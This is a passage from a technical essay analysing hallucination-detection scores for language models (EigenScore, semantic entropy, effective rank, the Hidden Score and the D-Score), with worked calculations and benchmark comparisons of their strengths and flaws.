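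EigenScore's lead over lexical similarity also depends on how strictly the evaluation defines a correct answer. When Chen and colleagues judge CoQA answers by word overlap with the reference, the lead is 0.6 points at a lenient threshold of 0.3 and 4.2 points at a strict threshold of 0.7. They take this to mean that detection improves under a rigorous standard. But the strict threshold may also fail some answers that are right but worded differently. Questions that allow many wordings would then have more answers marked wrong and also more spread, which would help EigenScore even if the model were sure of its answers.

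Sampling settings also affect how diverse the answers are. Dividing a model's raw scores by a temperature T raises each token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A 90–10 choice between two tokens becomes about 99–1 at a temperature of 0.5 and 75–25 at a temperature of 2, while a 50–50 choice stays as it is. At a low temperature, answers therefore vary mainly when the model is unsure, whereas at a high temperature they also vary when it is fairly confident. This fits the finding that EigenScore and lexical similarity both lose accuracy sharply once the temperature exceeds 1. When Chen and colleagues adopted another paper's settings on CoQA, with five samples for the LLaMA models, EigenScore reached 71.2 on LLaMA-7B instead of 80.4.

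### Results on newer models

OpenHalDet is a more current benchmark that covers 17 datasets, including question answering, summarisation, arithmetic, code and tool use. It runs every detector on the same generated answers. A separate language model compares each answer with the references and labels it correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the benchmark leaves out the abstentions. These are the average AUROCs, again multiplied by 100.

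| Model | EigenScore | Lexical similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 65.07 | 69.16 | 66.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.25 | 65.26 | 73.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.87 | 60.91 | 64.84 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.29 | 62.72 | 68.55 |

EigenScore ranks below both simpler scores on all four models, though it nearly ties with lexical similarity on Qwen3-8B. It is also much slower than perplexity, mainly because it requires five extra answers to each question. On the smallest model, Li and colleagues needed about 434 seconds to score up to 100 examples with EigenScore and 4.5 seconds with perplexity.

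The scores behind these averages vary widely. On Qwen3-14B, EigenScore reaches 96.30 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, and 50.06 on XSum, a summarisation set. An arithmetic problem has one answer, but two good summaries of an article can select different points, so variety between summaries is weak evidence that either is wrong.

Part of the drop since 2024 probably comes from the implementation. Li and colleagues represent each answer by the average of its tokens' hidden states at the last layer, but Chen and colleagues had found that the final layers do much worse than the middle ones, and that the last token does better than an average over tokens. The choice of hidden states can't explain the whole drop, because lexical similarity, which doesn't use them, also fell on CoQA, from 74.8 with LLaMA-7B to between 56.4 and 69.9 with the four newer models. The remaining causes must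 lie in the models, the sampling (Li and colleagues sample five answers at a temperature of 1) or the labels.

The benchmark is also weaker evidence than it seems that wrong answers spread more than right ones. None of EigenScore's figures in the benchmark falls below 50, even on datasets where it hardly separates right from wrong answers. Li and colleagues use a shared rule to set each score's direction and describe the results as a measure of separability. If the rule selects whichever direction works better, some of these figures could come from datasets on which wrong answers spread less than right ones.

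### The same answer, and wrong every time

Self-consistency cannot detect an error that the model repeats. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, LLaMA-7B is asked about the German princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor and correctly answers "electors" every time. In another, it is asked who has won the most Stanley Cups and answers the Detroit Red Wings every time, although the correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens. Both sets of answers have an EigenScore of −2.63, which is below the −1.74 threshold for suspicion, so neither is flagged. (These example scores use base-10 logarithms. With natural logarithms they would be about −6.)

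Wrong answers that a model gives consistently limit how well any consistency score can do. Suppose that all samples agree for 30 per cent of a model's wrong answers and 70 per cent of its right ones. Even if every other wrong answer scored higher than every right one, the AUROC could not exceed 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.81, because a tie between a consistent wrong answer and a consistent right one counts as half.

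Chen and colleagues propose feature clipping to make the model less fixed on one answer, so that a confident error varies between samples and the score can catch it. They observed that the second-to-last layer of LLaMA-7B contains many extreme values and suggested that these push the model towards overconfident answers. Their method keeps a running store of the hidden states of 3,000 tokens. For each coordinate, it finds the cutoffs for the highest and lowest 0.2 per cent of values and truncates anything beyond them while the model is writing.

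The largest reported gain is 1.8 points of AUROC, for lexical similarity. EigenScore gains at most 1.2 points, and even that depends on how the method sets the cut-offs.

| How clipping sets its cut-offs (LLaMA-7B, EigenScore) | CoQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 79.3 | 75.9 |
| From the current input alone | 78.1 | 74.8 |
| From a batch of inputs in advance | 79.9 | 75.3 |
| From the running store | 80.4 | 76.5 |

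Only the running store improves on no clipping for both datasets. The evidence that extreme values cause overconfidence is also limited. It consists of four example questions, two with many extreme values and repeated answers, and two with few extreme values and varied answers.

Clipping can help a detector only if it makes wrong answers vary more than right ones, and the three examples do not establish that it does. In the first, the model says every time that Freddie Mercury sang on "The Great Gig in the Sky". After clipping, one of the ten samples names the right singer, Clare Torry, but the score is still too low to flag the answer. The second asks for the top five wine-producing states. The model always says California, which counts as an error because the dataset's reference answer is Washington. After clipping, the answers are a mixture of California, Washington, New York and Michigan,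 and the score rises above the threshold. The third asks who the player is in Assassin's Creed 4. The model always answers Edward Kenway, which is correct, but the reference answer is "third-person perspective". After clipping, some samples name other characters, and EigenScore marks the answer as a hallucination. In both apparent successes, therefore, the model's original answer was reasonable, and clipping made the model less consistent.

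### Questions with more than one good answer

The opposite failure occurs when answers vary although the model has no doubt. The wine question, for example, asks for five states, so a model that knows all five could name a different one each time. Another printed question asks where the first Persian Gulf War took place. The model's answers include Iraq, Kuwait, "Iraq and Kuwait" and "in the middle east", all of them acceptable at some level of detail. Their EigenScore is −1.62, which is above the threshold, and the paper counts this as a successful detection because the reference answer is Israel.

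A loosely worded question allows several good answers, which raises the spread. It also makes a mismatch with the single reference answer more likely, and a mismatch counts as a hallucination. Ambiguity can therefore produce both a high score and a "wrong" label on the same question, which raises the AUROC as if the detector had found uncertainty in the model. This happens more than once in the printed examples, but they are too few to show how often it happens across the datasets.

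Wording can have the same effect. Two of the examples put a model that largely agrees with itself next to one that does not:

| Question | What the ten samples say | Different strings | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did they stop saying Mass in Latin? | 1969 nine times, 1965 once | 6 | −1.59 |
| Who said "have you no sense of decency"? | Welch five times, McCarthy four times, Stalin once | 5 | −1.85 |

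The first model is nearly unanimous and the second is split almost evenly between two people, yet EigenScore gives the first a higher score and marks it as suspicious. The first model's score is higher because its samples phrase 1969 in several ways, including a full sentence about the Roman Missal. In each case, the number of eigenvalues above the 0.001 floor equals the number of different strings, regardless of what they mean. Both verdicts count as correct, because the reference for the first question is "from 1967 onwards" and Welch is the right answer to the second. These are individual cases, but they show that EigenScore can match the correctness labels while giving the less indecisive model the higher score.

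### What preference tuning might change

The LLaMA and OPT models in the 2024 test had only learned to continue text. Developers usually train a chat model further on preferences. People, or another model, compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A common formulation rewards the model for preferred answers and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. Its ideal solution is

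p(answer after tuning) ∝ p(answer before tuning) × exp(r/β)

where r is the reward for the answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take a model that is evenly split between two dates for an event. If one answer earns a reward 1 higher than the other and β is 0.5, the split becomes 88 to 12. Two samples now agree 79 per cent of the time instead of half the time, and ten samples are all identical on more than a quarter of occasions. If the people comparing answers can't tell which date is right, the reward may come from tone or detail. The model would then repeat itself more without having learned anything about the event, and a consistency score would miss more of its errors.

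Tuning could also make EigenScore a better measure of the model's uncertainty if it mainly standardizes how the model phrases its answers, since that would remove variety in wording but leave the factual doubt. But tuning may also teach a model to say that it doesn't know, and EigenScore would not distinguish ten refusals from ten confident answers. OpenHalDet excludes abstentions, so it doesn't cover this case.

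None of the studies discussed here runs a spread score on the same model before and after preference tuning, or measures how much tuning narrows its samples, so we cannot tell from them which effect is larger. We would expect the lower figures for the instruction-tuned models in OpenHalDet if tuning hid uncertainty, but that benchmark also changed the layer, the number of samples, the temperature, the datasets and the labels. A clean test would ask the untuned and tuned versions of one model the same questions under the same settings, and compare the variety of their answers as well as the AUROC.

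The nearest evidence comes from a different way of making a model more decisive, which is to instruct it to reason step by step before answering. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 90.5 to 97.7 per cent and reduced the entropy of its probabilities over the options by 72 per cent. But those probabilities became worse at identifying errors, with AUROC falling from 86.0 to 77.4, because the model now gave high probabilities to its remaining wrong answers as well.

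Step-by-step prompting weakened EigenScore somewhat less than most of the other detectors. Cheng and colleagues compared detection with and without it across several models, datasets, prompting styles and ways of judging correctness. EigenScore's AUROC fell in 48 of 96 comparisons and perplexity's in 64. A likely reason is that reasoning moves the uncertainty from the final answer to the steps before it. Once the model has written out an argument for one option, the probability of its final token is high. Sampling the whole response again lets the model reason differently, so the answers can still diverge. Resampling doesn't avoid the effect of preference tuning in the same way, because tuning changes the probabilities from which the model draws every sample.

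## Does the log-determinant agree with semantic entropy?

EigenScore gave a higher score to a model that repeated one year in several wordings than to a model split between two names. Semantic entropy avoids that mistake by grouping answers by meaning before it measures their variety, so we can use it to check whether spread reflects diversity of meaning. If the log-determinant ranked questions the same way semantic entropy does, researchers could measure that diversity from hidden states, without a separate model to compare the answers.

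### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues applied it to hallucination detection in 2024. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, set out the procedure as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Use an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, to compare the answers in both directions.
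3. Put answers that imply each other into the same group.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and take the Shannon entropy.

If the group totals are p₁, p₂ and so on, then

SE = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Discrete semantic entropy uses the share of sampled answers in each group when the model's probabilities are not available. Suppose a model answers "Paris" six times, "It's Paris" twice and "Lyon" twice. The entropy over the three different texts is 0.95. "Paris" and "It's Paris" imply each other in the context of the question, so the groups have eight and two members and the semantic entropy is 0.50.

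### An ideal case

We can compare the two measures exactly if we assume that the hidden states encode meaning perfectly. We assume that each of K answers has a vector of length 1, and that two answers have identical vectors if they share a meaning and perpendicular vectors if they do not. We also assume that each vector's coordinates average zero, so the centring in EigenScore changes nothing.

If we list the answers group by group, the Gram matrix has a square block of ones for each meaning and zeros everywhere else. A block for n answers has one non-zero eigenvalue, which equals n. The non-zero eigenvalues of the whole matrix are therefore the group sizes n₁, …, n_M, where M is the number of meanings. They add up to K, and dividing them by K gives each group's share of the answers. Matrix entropy is the Shannon entropy of these shares, so here it equals discrete semantic entropy.

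EigenScore uses the same eigenvalues differently:

E = (1/K) [Σ log(nᵢ + α) + (K − M) log α]

Semantic entropy multiplies the logarithm of each share by the share itself, so a rare answer has limited influence. The log-determinant weights the logarithm of every eigenvalue equally, and each of the K − M directions that no answer occupies adds log α. With ten answers and α = 0.001, log α is −6.9, whereas the logarithm of a group size is at most 2.3.

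| Split of ten answers | Semantic entropy | Log-determinant score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −5.99 |
| 9-1 | 0.33 | −5.31 |
| 5-5 | 0.69 | −5.20 |
| 8-1-1 | 0.64 | −4.63 |
| 4-3-3 | 1.09 | −4.48 |
| 7-1-1-1 | 0.94 | −3.95 |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 | 0.00 |

Semantic entropy is higher for the 5-5 split than for the 8-1-1 split, but the log-determinant is higher for 8-1-1. EigenScore is therefore higher for a model that gives one answer eight times and two others once each than for a model evenly divided between two answers. The log-determinant is also nearly the same for 5-5 and 9-1, although the semantic entropy of 5-5 is more than twice as high.

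For ten answers and this value of α, a split into more groups always has a higher log-determinant than a split into fewer. Adding a group replaces a term of −6.9 with one of at least zero, and changing the balance between groups can't make up that difference. The log-determinant and semantic entropy always rank splits with the same number of groups in the same order. For ideal answers, the log-determinant therefore depends first on the number of meanings, and balance matters only when that number is the same.

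This causes few reversals, because more groups usually mean more entropy. Ten answers can be split into groups in 42 ways, which makes 861 pairs of splits. The two measures order only 15 of these pairs differently, and in each of those one split has exactly one more group than the other. We cannot turn this count into an error rate, because some splits are much more common than others in real samples. The reversals also depend on the regulariser. The 5-5 and 8-1-1 splits have equal log-determinants at α = 1, and 5-5 has the higher one when α is larger.

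Counting groups is also sensitive to the number of samples. A model that gives one answer 90 per cent of the time and each of ten others 1 per cent of the time has a true semantic entropy of 0.56, less than the 0.69 of a model evenly split between two answers. Ten samples from the first model will contain about two different answers on average, but a hundred will contain about seven, while the evenly split model never produces more than two. More samples would therefore give a better estimate of semantic entropy but make the log-determinant more likely to rank the first model as the more uncertain one. Chen and colleagues found that detection on Natural Questions improved up to about 15 samples and stayed roughly level up to 40, so the effect doesn't seem to hurt detection much in that range.

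### Kernel Language Entropy

In the ideal case, matrix entropy equals semantic entropy, which is an instance of a theorem by Nikitin and colleagues. They measure uncertainty by the von Neumann entropy, another name for matrix entropy, of a kernel. The kernel here is a table of similarities between answers that has no negative eigenvalues and a diagonal that sums to one. They prove that for any grouping of answers there is a kernel whose entropy equals the semantic entropy.

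The proof builds the kernel from the groups. A group with m members and total probability p gets a block whose entries are all p/m, and every entry outside the blocks is zero. The only non-zero eigenvalue of each block is then p. When p is the group's share of the samples, this kernel is the Gram matrix of the ideal case divided by K.

The theorem needs no assumption about embeddings because the person building the kernel already knows the groups. It supports matrix entropy as a formula for combining similarities, but it doesn't show whether a model's hidden states provide suitable similarities.

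Nikitin and colleagues developed their method because they consider the groups in semantic entropy too rigid. Grouping separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as from "house". In another of their examples, two models have groups of the same sizes, but one model's groups are closer in meaning. Semantic entropy gives both models the same score, while a kernel with intermediate similarities can give the model with the closer groups a lower score.

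They build their kernel from text in three steps. First, an entailment model compares each pair of answers and weights the link between them, with the highest weight for entailment, a lower one for neutral pairs and zero for contradictions. Next, a heat-diffusion calculation spreads similarity along these links, so that two answers can count as related through a third. Finally, they rescale the kernel so that its diagonal sums to one.

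Nikitin and colleagues tested their method on 12 models and five datasets, drawing ten samples at a temperature of 1 with a prompt that asked for complete sentences. On Llama 2 70B Chat, it had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on all five datasets, including 87 against 74 on biomedical questions and 84 against 77 on TriviaQA. On Falcon 40B Instruct, it did better on four datasets and slightly worse on Natural Questions. The gains were marginal across models without instruction tuning. These results favour graded similarity over strict groups, at least for sentence-length answers. They provide little evidence about hidden-state spread, because the experiments include neither EigenScore nor a kernel built from embeddings, which they leave to future work. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) instead uses the von Neumann entropy to estimate uncertainty over a model's next token.

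### Effective rank as a count of meanings

*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* is closer to EigenScore because it uses the middle-layer hidden state of each sampled answer's last token. It divides the singular values of the matrix of these vectors by their sum, then takes the exponential of the normalized values' Shannon entropy. The paper interprets the result as the "effective number of distinct semantic categories".

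In the ideal case, the exponential of semantic entropy would be a reasonable count of this kind. The paper gives the example of shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which yield 1.89 effective categories, and suggests that the small shares are more likely to be noise than real alternatives. But its method uses singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues. For an ideal 8-1-1 split these are 2.83, 1 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives shares of 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21, for an effective rank of 2.63. Taking square roots roughly doubles each stray answer's share, and the 8-1-1 split again scores higher than a 5-5 split, whose effective rank is 2.

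The paper proves that effective rank never exceeds the number of non-zero singular values, and equals it only when those values are all equal. The proof is only about directions, and one of the paper's experiments casts doubt on whether those directions correspond to meanings. The experiment computed the effective rank of the hidden states at three consecutive layers for single answers from Llama-2-7b-chat, then averaged over positions in the stack. The result was about 1.9 for most answers, even though a single answer has no alternatives to count. It also barely predicted hallucination, with an AUROC of about 0.57.

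### The claim for Semantic Volume

Li and colleagues, who proposed Semantic Volume, describe semantic entropy as a special case of their log-determinant. They argue that semantic entropy considers only the variety between groups of answers, while the log-determinant also captures differences within them. Their theorems do not prove that semantic entropy is a special case, because they relate the log-determinant only to differential entropy and assume Gaussian answer vectors in a high-dimensional space. The Gaussian assumption excludes the case where semantic entropy is most informative, when a model's answers form separate groups.

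The log-determinant and semantic entropy can disagree even when the vectors encode meanings perfectly. With Li and colleagues' 20 samples and regulariser of 10⁻¹⁰, and before any reduction in dimensions, a 10-10 split has a log-determinant of −409.9 and a semantic entropy of 0.69. An 18-1-1 split has −388.5 and 0.39, so the two measures rank the splits in opposite orders. For the log-determinant to generalise semantic entropy, some choice of vectors would have to make the two agree, as the block kernel does for matrix entropy, and perfectly encoded meanings are the obvious candidate.

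The log-determinant also measures differences within groups, which semantic entropy is designed to remove. These differences may help a detector if a model varies its wording more when it is unsure. Otherwise they add noise.

### When the vectors are not ideal

Hidden states differ from the ideal case in two ways. Answers with the same meaning have somewhat different vectors, and answers with different meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. To see the effect of each difference, suppose that every cosine that differs from its ideal value equals 0.9.

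| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Matrix entropy | Log-determinant score | Effective rank (singular values) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two meanings, 5-5, at right angles | 0.69 | 0.69 | −5.20 | 2.00 |
| Two meanings, 5-5, cosine 0.9 between them | 0.69 | 0.20 | −5.37 | 1.62 |
| One meaning in ten wordings, cosine 0.9 between any two | 0 | 0.50 | −1.84 | 5.81 |

Overlap between meanings mostly affects matrix entropy, which falls by more than two-thirds even though the model is as uncertain as before. The log-determinant changes little because the eigenvalue for the second direction is still far larger than the regulariser.

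Different wordings affect the log-determinant much more. Ten paraphrases of one answer produce ten non-zero eigenvalues. Nine of them are only 0.1, but that is still far above 0.001. The resulting score, −1.84, is higher than that of any ideal split into seven unrelated meanings. The effective rank is 5.81, which is also very high for a single meaning. Matrix entropy gives a smaller false signal, placing these paraphrases between the ideal 9-1 and 5-5 splits.

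Real examples show the same effects. The case study in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* includes a question about whom the temple of Vesta was built for. The sampled answers, "Vesta" and "the goddess vesta", mean the same thing, but their effective rank is 1.71. For a question about thyroid hormone analogues, the answers name the same two hormones in three slightly different ways, and the effective rank is 2.02. For a question about genes that affect the response to warfarin, some answers list two genes, in either order, and others add a third, and the effective rank is 2.03. The hormone and gene questions therefore have almost the same effective rank, although only the gene answers differ in content.

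Chen and colleagues print the eigenvalues for the two cases that opened this section, so we can make a more direct comparison. Grouping the answers by hand gives a 9-1 split on the year Mass in Latin ended and a 5-4-1 split on who asked "have you no sense of decency". We can also compute the matrix entropy from the eigenvalues.

| Question | Semantic entropy | Matrix entropy | EigenScore (base 10) |
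|---|---|---|---|
| Latin Mass | 0.33 | 0.76 | −1.59 |
| "No sense of decency" | 0.94 | 0.70 | −1.85 |

Matrix entropy also ranks the questions in the wrong order, though by a smaller margin. In both cases the largest eigenvalue is more than three-quarters of the total, because answers to the same question have much in common and EigenScore's centring does not remove their average. The rest has to reflect differences in both meaning and wording. Matrix entropy matches semantic entropy only if the vectors separate meaning from wording, which they do not do for these questions.

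Overlap can also be useful. When Chen and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B from whom the United States won its independence, the samples included England, Britain and Great Britain. A strict entailment model could reasonably treat England and Great Britain as different answers, which would suggest that LLaMA-7B was uncertain. But the vectors lie close together, the matrix entropy is only 0.28, and EigenScore stays below the threshold for flagging an answer. The four other scores that Chen and colleagues tried all flagged the answer, which the dataset counts as correct. Semantic entropy only estimates uncertainty about the facts, so the log-determinant isn't always wrong when the two disagree.

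### Head-to-head results

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues report that EigenScore beats semantic entropy on CoQA for all three of their models. When sentence similarity determines which answers are correct, EigenScore has an AUROC of 71.9 against 63.1 for semantic entropy on OPT-6.7B, 71.2 against 64.9 on LLaMA-7B, and 72.8 against 65.3 on LLaMA-13B. However, they took the semantic entropy figures from an earlier paper instead of running the method themselves. They matched that paper's number of samples, but the two scores may still have been computed from different answers, and some of the gap could come from sampling, clipping or labelling.

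*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* compares the methods more fairly because it tests them all in one setup. It draws ten answers per question at a temperature of 1 and averages the results over TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and the biomedical dataset BioASQ.

| Model | EigenScore | Semantic entropy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 76.2 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
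| Llama-2-13b-chat | 75.2 | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.1 | 77.4 | 77.7 |

For every model, the average scores of EigenScore and semantic entropy differ by less than half a point. EigenScore does better in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy in four, and they tie in one. Effective rank leads on all three averages, but by at most 0.6 points. The paper doesn't give error margins. In Nikitin and colleagues' experiments, the error margin on a single AUROC was usually about three points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The main practical advantage of the hidden-state scores here is speed, since they took 9.5 seconds per question, compared with 11.7 for semantic entropy, which needs the entailment model.

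We would expect near-equal results from the ideal case. The datasets mostly call for short answers, which allow few wordings per meaning, so counting different texts is nearly the same as counting meanings. Only a small fraction of possible splits then produce opposite rankings. Longer answers should make the measures differ more, since almost every sample would have its own wording.

Temperature affects the two measures in similar ways. On Mistral-7B, both do best at 0.5 or 1. At 0.1, where the samples are almost all alike, EigenScore averages 64.6 and semantic entropy 67.4. At 2, they average 62.6 and 63.5.

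Li and colleagues found a clearer advantage for their log-determinant. On 5,000 TriviaQA questions, half of which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had answered wrongly, it had an AUROC of 79.7, compared with 73.9 for semantic entropy and 73.3 for lexical similarity. They computed all three from 20 samples per question from the same model. But the vectors came from a separate sentence-embedding model, so we can't tell from this result whether hidden states would do as well. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is also small, and its answers may be more varied than those of larger models. They report that most methods, including theirs, did slightly worse on answers from a larger model, though theirs kept its lead.

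Two scores can have the same AUROC while failing on different questions, so comparing AUROCs doesn't show whether the scores agree. Li and colleagues come closest to testing agreement with histograms for right and wrong answers, in which the distributions of semantic entropy and Semantic Volume closely resemble each other. But two scores can have matching histograms and still rank individual questions quite differently. A rank correlation across questions would be more informative, particularly if it were computed separately for questions whose answers vary in wording and questions whose answers vary in meaning.

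## What can the tokens of a single answer say about doubt?

EigenScore and semantic entropy both need several answers to the same question. Generating them takes time, and sometimes only one text exists, such as a finished article. The Hidden Score and the D-Score estimate doubt from a single text, with no alternatives to compare.

### The Hidden Score

Sriramanan and colleagues join the prompt and the answer into one sequence of m tokens and feed it through a model by teacher forcing. The hidden states at one layer form a table H with d rows and m columns. The Hidden Score is

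HS = (1/m) log det(HᵀH) = (2/m) Σ log σᵢ

where the σᵢ are the singular values of H. The formula has no regulariser and subtracts no average. It doesn't need a regulariser as long as the text has fewer tokens than the hidden state has coordinates and no token's vector is an exact combination of the others. Sriramanan and colleagues also tried a centred version and saw no noticeable difference. They divide by m to remove the score's explicit dependence on length.

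Their motivation is that a model that answers a question falsely on one run often answers it truthfully on another, so its training must have left some trace of the truth. They infer that the model is sensitive to false content in text it processes, and that this sensitivity shows up in the hidden states. They acknowledge assuming that the training data covered the topic reasonably well.

This reasoning suggests that true and false texts produce different hidden states, but it does not explain why the states for false texts should enclose the larger volume. It is equally compatible with those states bunching together, so only experiments support treating a larger volume as a sign of falsehood.

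### One text is one draw

The Gaussian entropy formula supports EigenScore, with some repairs, but not the Hidden Score. EigenScore's ten vectors come from independent draws from the model's distribution over answers. A single text is one draw, however long it is, and one draw gives no information about variance. Its tokens are not further draws, because the model generates each one based on those before it.

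We could instead treat the tokens as a sample from the distribution of vectors that this text produces. The log-determinant would then describe how unpredictable the vector is at a random position in the text. This quantity is well defined, but it reflects the variety within an existing text, so a confident model writing about many things would score high on it.

The Hidden Score doesn't rank texts by this entropy either. The identity that connects EigenScore to a Gaussian entropy depends on the number of vectors, which is fixed for EigenScore but changes from text to text for the Hidden Score. Two texts can therefore have the same Hidden Score and different Gaussian entropies.

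The hidden states of one text contain information about uncertainty, because each column of H at the last layer determines the model's probabilities for the next token. But those probabilities depend on the column's direction relative to the model's fixed output weights, whereas the log-determinant depends only on the columns' lengths and the angles between them. Rotating every column in the same way would leave the Hidden Score unchanged but could completely change the next-token probabilities. Raimondi and colleagues prove that rotation doesn't change the D-Score either. Any link between these scores and uncertainty must therefore come from the way trained models happen to arrange their hidden states, and only experiments can establish whether such a link exists.

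Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for such a regularity, using a different measure of spread. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, they estimate how many dimensions a text's token vectors locally occupy from the distances between each vector and its near neighbours. Across four models and 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens each, this number correlates strongly with the text's average surprisal. They explain the correlation through the last layer, whose hidden states map linearly to the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. In simplified cases, they show that the entropy of those probabilities rises with the number of dimensions the raw scores occupy.

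This is the best reason to think that token spread is related to uncertainty, but the uncertainty is about the next word. A poem or a list of surnames has high average surprisal without containing any error, and a popular misconception has low surprisal. The dimension also rises when Viswanathan and colleagues shuffle a text's tokens, which destroys its sense and leaves no claim to be unsure about. They point out that in earlier work on the last tokens of many texts, shuffling lowered the dimension. Evidently, results for the last tokens of many texts don't carry over to the tokens of a single text, and even the direction of an effect can differ.

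### Adding up the new directions

We can see what the Hidden Score measures by building up the volume one token at a time. The area of a parallelogram is its base times its height, and the volume of a slanted box is the area of its base times the height of the next edge above that base. The Gram–Schmidt process, the standard procedure for turning a set of vectors into perpendicular ones, extends this to any number of vectors. Let rₜ be the distance from token t's vector to the span of the earlier vectors, meaning the set of all weighted sums of them. For the first token, r₁ is just the vector's length. Then

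det(HᵀH) = r₁² × r₂² × … × rₘ²

HS = (1/m) Σ log rₜ²

The Hidden Score is therefore the average, over all tokens, of how much each token's vector adds beyond the earlier ones. For example, a text of four tokens could have squared distances of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, where the last token's vector nearly repeats what came before. A second text is the same except that its last token has a squared distance of 0.9.

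| Token | Squared distance, text with near-repeat | Logarithm | Squared distance, text with novel token | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 4 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| Mean | | −1.50 | | −0.37 |

One token accounts for the whole difference between the two scores, and in the first text it contributes more than three-quarters of the total. Because of the logarithm, a token that adds almost nothing affects the score much more than one that adds a lot. Repetition should therefore lower the score, and unusual words may raise it, whether or not the model is uncertain.

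A model's attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so later tokens cannot change an earlier token's vector or its distance rₜ. The Hidden Score is therefore a running average with one fixed term per token, just as the logarithm of perplexity is a running average of surprisals. But surprisal measures how improbable a token was among all the tokens that could have come next, while rₜ compares the token's vector only with the vectors of tokens that did appear.

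The prompt therefore also contributes the same terms whatever the answer is. Suppose the log squared distances average −1 over a 20-token prompt and −2 over the answer. The score is −1.5 for a 20-token answer and −1.75 for a 60-token answer, although the typical answer token is no different. Dividing by m removes the simplest effect of length but leaves this one. A further effect is likely because later tokens have more earlier vectors, spanning a larger space, that could account for them.

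A factual error often occupies only a few tokens, so averaging over the whole text dilutes its effect. If a wrong name doubles the squared distance of one token in a 100-token text, the score rises by only 0.007. Sriramanan and colleagues give an example of two nearly identical passages about a television special on a dinosaur fossil. The false version changes "Ballad" to "Song" in the title, Allosaurus to Tyrannosaurus, Late Jurassic to Early Jurassic and the Discovery Channel to the National Geographic Channel. The rest of the text and the total number of tokens are the same.

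The example comes from the training data for FAVA, a project on classifying and correcting hallucinations, in which a GPT model inserted errors into accurate passages. Sriramanan and colleagues ran their scores on 250 pairs of accurate and altered passages, with the reference documents in the prompt. On Llama-2-7B, the Hidden Score had an AUROC of 51.4 (multiplied by 100, as below), no better than guessing with this many passages, while perplexity reached 74.2. The Hidden Score averages over the long reference documents, which are identical for both versions, as well as the answer, whereas perplexity averages over the answer alone. The inserted words also had high surprisal without adding much volume, so the Hidden Score can't simply be a geometric version of surprisal.

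Measuring spread across layers instead of tokens avoids the averaging. In *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) score each token by the log-determinant of the covariance of its hidden states across all layers. In the sentence "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country", the score spikes at "Portugal" (Praia is the capital of Cape Verde). They argue that an average over the text, or the last token alone, would hide the spike. They train a classifier on the sequence of scores together with two other measures, so their good results don't show that the log-determinant works as a detector without labels.

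### Conflict as extra directions

In July 2026 Raimondi and colleagues gave the one explicit account of how an error could widen the spread of a single text's tokens. Their D-Score works on the same uncentred table H. For a chosen tolerance τ greater than 1, it is

D = the number of singular values σᵢ with σ₁/σᵢ ≤ τ

where σ₁ is the largest. If the singular values are 20, 12, 5, 3 and 1 and τ is 5, the floor is 20/5 = 4 and the D-Score is 3. Shrinking the last value from 1 to 0.1 would leave the D-Score at 3 but lower the Hidden Score by 0.92. The D-Score depends on the strongest directions and ignores the near-repeats that dominate the Hidden Score.

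They consider only errors that leave an internal trace, which they formally define as model-internal hallucinations. A text is a model-internal hallucination if it contains an unsupported claim that an ideal probe, with access to everything inside the model, would give a low probability of being supported. They acknowledge that nobody can build this probe. They hypothesize that the probability of a model-internal hallucination never falls as the D-Score rises.

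The proposed mechanism splits the hidden states into two tables, H = S + C. S is the coherent part, which carries the text's content, its grammar and what should come next. C is the conflict part, which carries counter-evidence, uncertainty or a sense of missing support. Their Proposition 1 makes three assumptions:

1. The singular directions of C are at right angles to those of S.
2. The largest singular value of C is no larger than that of S.
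3. At least q singular values of C are as large as σ₁(S)/τ.

Under these assumptions the D-Score of S + C is at least q higher than the D-Score of S.

To prove this, we choose axes in which S + C splits into two blocks, one containing only S and the other only C, which we can do because all the directions are perpendicular. The singular values of S + C are then those of S and C together. By the second assumption, the largest is still σ₁(S), so the floor stays at σ₁(S)/τ and every direction that counted before still counts. By the third assumption, q directions from C also clear the floor.

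The mathematics is correct, so the mechanism's value depends on whether the assumptions describe a real model.

### Testing the assumptions

Each singular value comes with a direction in the space of hidden states and a pattern of weights over the tokens, which shows where in the text that direction appears and how strongly. The proposition requires S and C to be perpendicular in both their hidden-state directions and their token patterns. A model may plausibly store doubt along separate directions, which would satisfy the first requirement, but the second is much harder to meet.

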